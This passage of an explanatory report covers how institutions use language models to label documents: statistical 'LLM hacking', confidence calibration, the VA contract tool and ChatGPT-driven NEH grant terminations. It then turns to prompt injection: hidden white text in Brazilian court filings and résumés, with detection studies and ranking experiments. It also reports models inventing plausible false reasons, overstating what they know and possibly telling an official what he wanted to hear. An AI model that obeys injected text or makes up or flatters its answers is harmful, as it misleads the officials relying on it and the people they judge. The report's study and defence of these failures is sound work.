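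Set-ups that produced a false effect on one model usually didn't on the next model released. The effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on the peer reviews and 32 of 44 on the food logs. This helps researchers catch a result that depends on one lucky prompt, but it also means that a prompt's behaviour on one model is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. An institution may not know that its model has changed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that suppliers' hosted models "may change silently over time". *OLAF* (2025) notes that published studies sometimes omit the prompt, the model version or the settings, so other researchers can't repeat the work.

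### When small changes reverse a conclusion

Institutions also use labels to count and compare, for instance to see whether complaints about delays are more common in one region than another. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied how often language-model labels lead to the wrong conclusion in such comparisons. "Hacking" here has the statistical sense of producing a false result, deliberately or accidentally, through the choice of model, prompt or settings.

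The study covered 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets, such as identifying misinformation, humour or the political leaning of a statement. The team ran 18 models on 199 prompts, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. It then made 2,361 comparisons between two groups of texts. One of them asked whether Conservative Party manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each comparison, the team fitted the same equation once with human labels and once with the language model's:

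log[P / (1 − P)] = α + βx

P is the probability that a text has the label, and x is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β differs from zero by more than chance would explain, at the usual 5% level, the researcher concludes that the groups differ.

When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. These figures measure how easily someone could find a desired result by trying enough combinations, and every task had at least 90. With a false-positive rate of only 5%, 90 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.99). The combinations aren't independent, because they label the same texts, but the number of attempts clearly matters.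 With only the seven best models, the 94.4% figure fell to 69.7%.

The average risk is more informative for an honest user who picks one reasonable combination. Baumann and colleagues calculate it by adding the rates of false positives, missed differences and reversed differences, then dividing the sum by two, which gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
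|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Larger models reduced the overall risk from about 50% to 31% and also returned fewer invalid answers. The risk fell almost entirely because they missed or reversed fewer real differences. The largest Llama model still reported differences that weren't there about as often as the smallest.

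High accuracy doesn't prevent this. On one task, some combinations had an F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors distort a comparison when they are more common in one group. Suppose an agency receives 5,000 letters from each of two regions, and 500 letters from each are complaints. The tool finds 475 of the complaints from the first region but only 375 from the second, where people phrase them differently, and it makes no other mistakes. The tool is 98.5% accurate, yet the agency would conclude that complaints are significantly more common in the first region.

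The study didn't test trained classifiers, so it doesn't show that they would do better, and their errors can be just as uneven. But rewording a prompt is quicker than retraining a classifier, so it is much easier to search for a convenient result with a language model, or to stumble on one. In the study, detailed prompts and prompts with examples offered little protection, since these choices explained almost none of the variation in risk.

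A small number of human labels helped more. With 100 human labels and no language model, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the team mixed human and language-model labels without a statistical correction. But a sample of 100 misses many real differences. The 18 models tested are also well behind current ones. Thomas and colleagues' results suggest that newer models produce fewer false positives on at least one simple task, but that isn't enough to estimate how much, if at all, the 31% has fallen across the other tasks.

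### Why a stated confidence is not a calibrated score

To test whether a tool's scores are calibrated, an evaluator groups documents by score and uses reference labels to see how often the tool was right in each group. In an invented example, a tool gives 600 letters a score of 0.95 and labels 540 of them correctly, or 90%. It gives another 400 letters a score of 0.70 and gets 240 right, or 60%. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

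0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.07

A classifier's softmax scores aren't automatically calibrated, and neural networks are often overconfident. But there is a simple correction. The evaluator divides the six raw values z by a constant T before applying softmax, and chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled documents:

score for category k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_6 / T)]

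A T above 1 lowers the top score and leaves the label unchanged. The correction works until the incoming documents change.

When a language model writes its own confidence figure, nothing ties that figure to how often the model is right, and a different prompt can produce a different figure. If the model writes 0.95 beside nearly every answer, no correction to the figures can separate the good answers from the bad. Models can also report knowledge they lack. Wang and Song asked models whether a name belonged to a specific real person and told them not to guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported recognising 19.9% of the names unconnected to such a person, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

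Stated confidence can still help decide which documents people should check first. Baumann and colleagues used it this way, and in one method they trained a separate model to predict labelling errors from the stated confidence and the label. Training it required human labels to show how stated confidence related to actual errors. A better option, where the supplier allows it, is to read the language model's internal probabilities for the listed categories, as Rafe and Das did with Gemma. Evaluators can test and correct those probabilities as they would a classifier's scores.

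### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 a US executive order gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for veterans, part of the work went to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then under Elon Musk. In *DOGE Days*, Lavingia describes the existing method as "manual and tedious": staff found the PDF of a contract, contacted the people responsible and worked out whether the VA needed it. His tool took over part of this human review. It did not replace a trained classifier, and there is no earlier error rate to compare with the tool's.

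ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the reporters' source also supplied at least some results from the first attempts to run the code. Lavingia had finished the first version of it on his second day on the job.

The tool made two passes over each contract, using an older OpenAI model. In the first, the model was prompted to extract ten details, including the supplier's name and the total value, and to write "Not found" for any that were missing. In the second, the model classified the contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for a contract that the VA could cancel. Both passes included only the first 10,000 characters (about 2,500 words) of the contract.

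ProPublica published the prompt with comments from experts. The prompt instructed the model to keep contracts for direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, and for necessary consultants whose work VA staff could not do. It also instructed the model to flag services "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and anything that staff could easily do themselves. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

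In the first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page and sometimes received an outdated version of the contract with a larger amount. The identical figure suggests a common cause, but ProPublica doesn't identify one. The correct values were in public databases, so extracting them was unnecessary.

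In the second pass, the model gave plausible reasons for poor decisions. It flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that the service was remote from patient care and staff "could likely" provide it. It flagged another contract after marking every detail as "not found", assuming that the contract covered "administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. As in Wang and Song's test, the model filled a gap in the evidence with a guess, but here the guess was also false.

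The model caused some of these errors. The prompt listed compliance reviews and several kinds of audit as exceptions, but the model still flagged many such contracts as "soft services". It also misread amounts that were on the page. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Other faults came from the tool's design, so a better model wouldn't have fixed them. The model couldn't judge the parts of a contract it never received. The prompt protected the "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but told the model to flag "healthcare technology management", and a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts could fit either description. The prompt also left important terms undefined and provided no answer for contracts with too little information. Lavingia and his colleagues revised it after finding errors, but ProPublica found that these corrections dealt only with contracts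 the tool had failed to flag.

Haste made these problems worse. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA already had under contract, although newer ones could accept more than 50 times as much text. A trial on a few hundred contracts that procurement staff had already judged would probably have exposed most of the problems, including the repeated $34 million figure.

Lavingia accepts that the tool made mistakes. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said VA staff corrected the contract values and no contract was terminated "without human review". The VA also said its employees, including contracting experts, reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The tool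 may not have caused those cancellations, since staff may have had other reasons.

How much protection the staff review gave depends on how much time people had. The VA's inspector general examined the wider set of contract terminations in a September 2026 report. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the terminations generally complied with the requirements despite the strict deadlines. A blog post on the findings, Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), says that on one day in February 2025 officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions. That was before Lavingia arrived, so it doesn't show how carefully staff checked his list, but it is a reason not to assume the check was thorough.

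Wrong contract values also appeared elsewhere in the process. The VA ended contracts worth $1.1 billion, far less than the $120.9 billion it had first reported, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). A $74 million contract was listed at more than $21 billion because a VA dashboard miscalculated values and officials didn't know contracting terms, according to Bureaucracy Times.

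ProPublica could not establish how many of the 2,000 or more flagged contracts the VA later canceled. Measuring the tool's precision would require a reliable judgment on whether the VA needed each flagged contract, rather than a count of cancellations.

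## Who decides what a category means?

The meaning of many categories is as open to dispute as which contracts the VA "needed". Before a tool can be right or wrong about "urgent", "abusive" or "needed", someone has to decide what the word covers. A narrow classifier learns that decision from labelled examples, while a prompted language model gets part of it from the prompt and the rest from its general training.

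### Examples and instructions

Suppose the housing agency from the earlier example trains a classifier to find urgent letters. Its staff label several thousand old letters, marking a letter urgent if the tenant has a court date within two weeks and routine if the landlord has only threatened to sue. The classifier will learn an approximation of this rule even if nobody writes it down, because most letters that mention a court date will be labeled urgent and most that mention only a threat will be labeled routine.

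Anyone with the labelled letters can work out what the staff meant. A tenants' group could pick out 200 letters about threats, find that staff marked 190 of them routine, and argue that this is a mistake. If the agency agrees, it can relabel the letters and retrain the classifier.

Labels also show whether a category has a settled meaning at all. Two clerks label the same letters, and an evaluator calculates a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

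κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of letters on which the clerks agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose both clerks mark 10% of letters urgent and they agree on 88% of all letters. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The clerks agree on only a quarter of the letters that at least one of them marked urgent. Before training anything, the agency would learn that its staff don't share a definition of "urgent".

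Training labels show what the staff meant by a category, but the classifier may have learned to detect something else, such as a scanner's stamp. An institution that bought a ready-made classifier may never have had the labels.

With a language model, the agency could ask "Is this letter urgent?" and get answers on the first day. But that question leaves things open, such as how soon the danger must be, whether a threat counts, and whether a broken boiler in January does. The model will settle these points roughly according to how people use "urgent" in its training text, and the agency won't get a list of the model's choices.

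A longer prompt closes some of these gaps. The agency could add the two-week rule and state that threats are routine. But the model would still have to decide who "they" are in a letter saying "they're coming on Friday." Clerks have to interpret written rules too, but they can ask a supervisor when they are unsure. A prompted model will usually answer anyway, unless the prompt offers it another option.

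### The humanities grants

In early April 2025, US officials ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. The recipients sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) describes much of what the officials did in detail in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. The officials added ChatGPT to two existing methods, staff ratings and a keyword list, rather than using it to replace a trained classifier.

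An executive order of 20 January 2025 required agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology" as high, medium, low or not applicable.

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, the cost-cutting team behind the VA tool, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already started searching the grant descriptions for keywords. His list of "detection codes" included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay", and he sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted these headings were subjective.

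Fox then used ChatGPT to look for connections to DEI in the grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He submitted each grant's short description from the staff spreadsheet and asked each time, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required an answer of less than 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." and gave a brief explanation. It also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description", according to a list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs (ACLS, 2026). Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

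The prompt didn't define DEI, and the government admitted that Fox was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" meant that a project could count without promoting DEI or even being mainly about it. The limit of 120 characters, or about 20 words, left ChatGPT room to name one connection but not to assess how strong it was. The prompt also gave ChatGPT no option to answer that a description was unclear.

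Many of the results made little sense. McMahon recounts that ChatGPT answered "Yes" for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, for an edition of surviving Roman laws, and for digitising old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered "Yes" for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a reading programme for veterans and other residents of West Texas. The stated reason for the "No" was that the project "focuses on veterans".

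ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. Such wording in a description probably made a "Yes" more likely, but applicants had good reason to use it, because the law that governs the NEH tells it to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage".

One of the best-known examples comes from a spreadsheet among the exhibits, not from the ruling. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a request from the High Point Museum in North Carolina to replace its ageing heating, ventilation and air conditioning. ChatGPT answered "Yes" on the grounds that better preservation fitted the goal of "providing greater access to diverse audiences". The museum had already begun the work when it lost the grant, but it recovered about 70% of the award through a termination clause.

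ChatGPT assessed 11 requests for this kind of equipment and flagged only two. The other was from a museum in Vermont, and ChatGPT's reason was that the project addressed environmental sustainability. When a category is undefined, a model can therefore label similar requests inconsistently as well as flag too many.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. That is possible, but nobody tested it. ChatGPT also answered "No" to some descriptions, including nine of the 11 equipment requests. The phrase "relate at all" could explain many answers by itself, since almost any project about people has some connection to diversity or inclusion.

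### How many grants did ChatGPT flag?

Rogelberg reports that DOGE analysed 1,163 grants with ChatGPT and that 1,057 were flagged, which would be 91%. The court papers don't support that rate.

According to ACLS, Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions. McMahon cites rows 2 to 1163 of his spreadsheet, which is also 1,162 rows, so the press figure may be the number of the last row.

In the ruling, 1,057 is the number of grants that officials identified as DEI and ended for that reason. McMahon takes the figure from the list of terminated grants, not from ChatGPT's answers. That list probably includes many grants that NEH staff had flagged, since, according to ACLS, Fox marked all of those as DEI. The ruling has no separate count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers.

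The officials also ended more than 300 grants without marking them as DEI. They spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, so a "No" from ChatGPT offered little protection. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to end grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

### Competing definitions

The officials questioned by the plaintiffs' lawyers in January 2026 had no shared definition of DEI. One of the grants was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, the worst anti-Black violence of the Reconstruction era. Fox agreed with ChatGPT's DEI label because "it's focused on a singular race". Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman at the time of the terminations, disagreed. He also rejected the label for a project to digitise African American newspapers. McMahon also needed a definition,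 and drew on two dictionaries and an appeals court's description of DEI as the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable.

ChatGPT's precision therefore depends on who supplies the reference labels. Its answer on the documentary is correct by Fox's standard but a false alarm by McDonald's. The museum's ventilation system would be hard to fit under any of these definitions, so some answers were wrong under all of them. But calculating a single error rate for the whole list requires choosing a definition first.

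NEH staff had, in effect, already labeled the grants. When ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a grant that staff had rated not applicable, an evaluator would have treated the disagreement as a reason to look more closely at the grant and the prompt. Fox was looking for more grants to end, so he added the grant to the list.

Either source was enough to get a grant marked as DEI. Such a rule combines the false alarms of both sources. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of unrelated grants, and their mistakes are independent, together they will wrongly flag 19% (1 − 0.9²). Requiring both to agree would reduce this to 1%, but they would miss more DEI grants.

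McDonald noticed some of the errors. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that funding should continue where the stated reason showed no DEI component. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then sent the termination letters under McDonald's name, with his permission, from email addresses outside the agency's usual channels.

### Responsibility for the labels

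The government argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. It said Fox had used the tool only to draw out the context of each grant. McMahon rejected this on 7 May 2026, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and used the answers to justify ending grants. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason.

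She concluded more broadly that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". An agency that uses a vague prompt can therefore be responsible for a rule that none of its staff wrote or would defend.

This case was easy because Fox had endorsed several of ChatGPT's reasons under oath. It would have been harder if an official had checked a sample of the answers, corrected the mistakes found there and missed a discriminatory answer. McMahon's reasoning seems to cover that situation too, but she didn't have to decide it. She also didn't have to consider the supplier's responsibility, since OpenAI was not a defendant.

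A more accurate tool, such as a classifier trained on thousands of careful DEI labels, would not have made the terminations lawful. McMahon found that the terminations violated the First Amendment because officials had ended grants over the viewpoint they believed the projects expressed, and it made no difference whether the officials were right about a particular project.

She also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. ChatGPT's stated reasons showed that it had flagged hundreds of grants solely because the projects involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Fox testified that he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race. His keyword list also counted against the government because it included terms such as "Indigenous" and "gay".

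McMahon also found that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the termination decisions themselves, which DOGE had no authority to do. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who acts with advice from a council, and the executive orders gave DOGE only an advisory role. The terminations would have been unlawful on this ground even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application and had not used ChatGPT.

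McMahon ruled that the terminations have no legal effect and permanently barred the government from enforcing them or ending the same grants again on similar grounds. The government must withdraw the termination letters and notify every affected recipient. Her order doesn't require immediate payment or prohibit agencies from using language models. Recipients who want to enforce a right to the money may need to go to the Court of Federal Claims.

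Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, reported the day after the ruling that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The plaintiffs had already appealed in August 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*) on different claims, about the closure of NEH offices and programmes. The hearing was set for 29 May 2026 (ACLS, *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*, 2026).

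### Are written instructions easier to inspect?

A supporter of language models could argue that this case shows their advantage. A trained classifier stores what it has learned as millions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. Fox's prompt was a few sentences long, and a judge with no technical training could see that it lacked a definition and that "at all" was too broad. ChatGPT also gave a reason for each answer, and McDonald noticed some of the mistakes by reading those reasons.

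This is a good argument as far as the instructions go, because people can read a prompt, criticise it and propose a better one, which they can't do with a network's internal values. But the prompt should be compared with the labelled examples, which people can also read. Labels show how someone decided particular cases, including difficult ones. Fox's prompt contained only the question, and ChatGPT supplied the meaning of the word that mattered most.

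The reasons explained less of the category's meaning than they appeared to. A sentence written to fit 120 characters may not reflect what produced the "Yes". If the reason for flagging the Albany house is that it celebrates Dutch colonial culture, a reader still can't tell which cultures count or whether another old house would get the same answer.

An institution has to keep several records to make a prompt as open to challenge as a set of labels. The first is the complete prompt, with a definition of each category and the name of whoever approved it. A definition works best with borderline examples that qualified people have labelled, as in OpenAI's method for content rules, because these show how the definition is meant to apply.

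The institution also has to record the model's exact version and settings, since the same words can produce different labels on another model. McMahon's ruling doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT that Fox used. Even a full record may not let anyone repeat the work once a supplier withdraws the model, so the institution should keep the text it submitted and every answer, including each "No". Fox's spreadsheet preserved descriptions and answers, so outsiders could find the nine equipment requests that ChatGPT hadn't flagged.

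The last record covers who reviewed each answer, which answers they overruled and why, and who had the authority to decide. This was the weakest part of the NEH record, which contains the acting chairman's objections but no sign that Fox or Cavanaugh seriously reviewed ChatGPT's reasons.

Records help the people affected only if those people can see them. One version of the termination letter told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT, so a museum director had no label to dispute. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, none of which revealed the keyword searches or the use of AI. Those details emerged only after McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest, about 3,700 more documents. A trained classifier's labels could have stayed hidden in the same way.

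## How can text inside a document steer the tool that reads it?

A language model processes an official's prompt together with the document, and the document's writer may want a particular result. Prompt injection is text placed in a document to instruct or sway a language model that reads it.

### Instructions and evidence in one stream

When the housing agency asks a language model to label a tenant's letter, the model receives the instructions and the letter as one text and calculates its answer from all of it. Developers put markers between the instructions and other material, and train their models to give the instructions priority. But the markers are just more tokens in the same text, and the training doesn't always work, so the model can still follow a sentence in the letter as an instruction.

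*O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note from CIJMG, an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais state courts in Brazil, attributes the problem to models' inability to tell instructions from data. This slightly overstates the weakness of the newest models. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the Mato Grosso bar association, Sagin acknowledges that advanced models increasingly resist simple attempts to steer them, but says no current system is immune.

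The text may be invisible to people. A PDF stores characters together with their colour, size and position, but most AI tools extract the characters and ignore how they look. White letters on a white page therefore reach the model as ordinary text. Sagin suggests checking for hidden text by selecting everything in the PDF, copying it and pasting it into a text editor, which takes five seconds.

### How this differs from fooling a classifier

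People have long tried to fool classifiers too. Spammers pad adverts with harmless words so that a filter will score them as ordinary mail, and job applicants stuff their résumés with keywords. Suppose a simple classifier adds 2 points for "eviction" and 1.5 for "court", subtracts 1 for "repair", and marks a letter urgent at 2 points or more. A tenant's letter about a routine repair starts at −1, and the tenant can raise it to 2.5 by adding the other two words in white text. A sentence asking for the urgent label would affect the score only through any scored words it contained.

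Text in a document can cause either kind of tool to assign the wrong label. But the tenant who stuffs keywords has to guess which words raise the classifier's score, and another agency's classifier might respond to different words. An instruction to a language model can be written in everyday language, and it may work on tools the writer knows nothing about.

Text inside a document can also change more than the label. In *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, lists distorted summaries, omitted arguments and altered priorities among the possible effects. The council treats leaks of confidential data as a separate group of risks. If the housing agency lets its tool open other tenants' files and send email, text in one letter could cause the tool to send those files to a stranger. A classifier with two possible outputs can't do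 this.

Most of this extra exposure comes from what the tool can return and what it can access. An agency avoids most of it by giving the language model only the classifier's old job and no access to anything else. The model then reads one letter and returns one of two labels, though the label can still be wrong.

### The Parauapebas case

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hidden text in a worker's statement of claim. According to Sagin, the text was white on a white background and contained an instruction for AI systems to respond to the claim superficially and leave the worker's documents unchallenged. The judge set a joint fine of 10% of the R$842,500.87 claim, about R$84,250 or $16,000, and reported the lawyers to the state bar.

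Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) says that Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps labour courts review documents and prepare drafts, reportedly found the text. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, also credits Galileu, which is available to every labour court in Brazil. Sagin instead writes that the court noticed anomalies in the document and revealed the words by changing the font colour. Both accounts could be true, since a judge might have checked the file after an alert. Galileu does some of the reading and drafting that staff used to do, so this is not a case of a language model replacing a trained classifier.

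Accounts also differ on whose software the text was meant for. In the Tom's Hardware headline *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the target is the court's AI. But the defendant's lawyer is the one who responds to a claim and challenges its documents, so the request makes most sense if it was aimed at that lawyer's software. Sagin thinks the text could have influenced a tool used by either side or by the court.

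The target made little difference to the penalty. The judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed a document containing the text, whether or not any tool followed it. The defendant had never responded to the claim, so there was no defence for the text to weaken. Sagin reports that the judge set the fine at 10%, when the law allows up to 20%, partly because the text did no actual harm. Brazilian law normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar, but the judge fined these lawyers personally, reasoning that this protection covers lawyers who are representing a client and that sabotaging the court's systems is not part of that work.

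Prevention depends partly on whose tool the text targets. A court can protect its own software, but it can't control what a small law firm uses to draft a defence.

### Later cases in Brazil

The state bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer after a court decision described hidden commands in a petition. Rondônia Dinâmica, a local news site, reports that the bar's president acted before the court's formal notice arrived. The suspension was a precaution that the bar's council still had to confirm, and the disciplinary case was only beginning.

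Courts and bar associations elsewhere also acted quickly. In Paraíba, an appeal judge refused to suspend fines totalling R$32,800 (PB Agora, *Caso inédito*, 2026). Two weeks later, PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026) reported that the state bar had suspended two lawyers during an investigation. Tavares also describes a case in São Paulo (*A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA*, 2026).

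Brazil's Supreme Court detected its first case of hidden text in a filing in September 2026. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that the court's technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin's staff to the hidden passages. They contained more than 400 words of argument for granting an extraordinary appeal, and suggested the outcome. The lawyer admitted adding them and said his client hadn't known. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his point. Zanin said he does not use AI to analyse cases.

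The same hidden passages would have been useless against the court's 2018 classifier, which was built to recognise six document types, including extraordinary appeals. It works from images of pages, on which white text doesn't show. Even if the words had reached it, they would mostly have raised the score for "extraordinary appeal", which was the correct label. Hidden arguments are only worth adding when a tool might summarise the case or help to draft a ruling.

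Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of R$3,242, about one twenty-sixth of the fine in Parauapebas. Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reports that Moraes fined a different lawyer R$5,000 a few days later. Brazilian courts evidently agree that the conduct deserves punishment but have not yet agreed on the size of the fine.

These cases are good evidence that lawyers try prompt injection. There is no sign that hidden text changed the result in Parauapebas or at the Supreme Court, so the cases are weak evidence that it works. They also can't show how common such attempts are, because only detected ones lead to fines.

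### Hidden text in résumés

Better figures are available for hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from production systems at hireEZ, a recruitment-software company that took part in the study. Of these, 83,277 came from a tool that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

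The team built two detectors. The cheaper one first uses fixed rules to flag text in a PDF that is smaller than about 4 points, almost the same colour as the background, or barely visible on the rendered page. About 2% of résumés contain flagged text. A language model then reads only the flagged excerpts and judges whether each is an attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident.

The second detector uses a model that can process images to compare the rendered pages with the extracted text and look for text that doesn't appear on the pages. The team ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés, using GPT-5, and checked samples by hand.

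| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Real attempts among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-comparing detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The rule-based detector's precision is therefore (517 × 1.00 + 276 × 0.60) / 793, or 86%. The image-comparing detector reached 93%, but it took 25 seconds per résumé instead of 1.4 and cost about $134 per 10,000 résumés instead of $1.

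The team used the cheaper detector for the full count, and it flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. That count includes false alarms, although Zhang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound. At 86% precision, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés, or 0.9% of the total, would be real attempts. The number of missed attempts is much less certain. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found none, but the true rate among unflagged résumés could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the detectors would have missed about 1,800 attempts among the 61,151 résumés, more than twice as many as they found there. The real share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

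The study's figures show a peak followed by a fall, although its abstract says that prevalence rose noticeably over the past one to two years. In the longer-running set, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate in the matching tool also fell, from around 1.5% to 1.0%, but the estimated monthly number of affected résumés there rose because the tool received more applications.

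More than 90% of the hidden text contained no instruction. It was mostly lists of skills, along with invented experience and requirements copied from job adverts. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" and count it as prompt injection because it might sway a language model. But it is also keyword stuffing, which applicants were already doing with hidden text in 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models. Hiding keywords may still make more sense than hiding instructions. Many newer systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match keywords, so a hidden skill can count while an instruction to the model gets lost.

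Explicit instructions appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching tool and 4.3% of those in the longer-running set, or roughly 140 résumés in total (one in 1,400). The higher share in the more recent set could mean that instructions are becoming more common, though the two sets also come from different employers. The team found none of the garbled strings that academic researchers generate by computer to defeat a particular model.

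The study doesn't show whether any of this helped an applicant get a job, because the résumés came without hiring decisions and the team chose not to test attacks on live systems.

### What happens when several applicants do it

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how text added to a résumé affects its ranking, using invented applicants. A model received a job description for an IT support specialist and ranked ten résumés presented in random order. The team then added one sentence to a résumé without adding any qualifications. In some runs the sentence praised the applicant, and in others it was an instruction to the model to favour the applicant.

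In one version, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, five had five years and five had ten. The table shows how many places an applicant rose on average when only their résumé contained the added sentence.

| Applicant | Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same experience as everyone else | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| | Order | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Among the more experienced half | Praise | 1.5 | 0.1 |
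| | Order | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Among the less experienced half | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| | Order | 6.5 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that the method is less effective on average when applicants differ in quality, but this is misleading for DeepSeek and the order. If the model normally ranks the experienced applicants first to fifth, their average place is third, so they can rise by only two places on average, and they did. The less experienced applicants would start at eighth on average, so their rise of 6.5 places would put them close to first, ahead of people with twice their experience.

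The benefit shrank as more applicants added the sentence. With DeepSeek and equally experienced applicants, it was close to zero once about 80% of them did so. Much of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose k of N equal applicants add the sentence and the model places all of them above the rest. Their average place improves from (N + 1)/2 to (k + 1)/2, so each gains on average:

(N + 1)/2 − (k + 1)/2 = (N − k)/2

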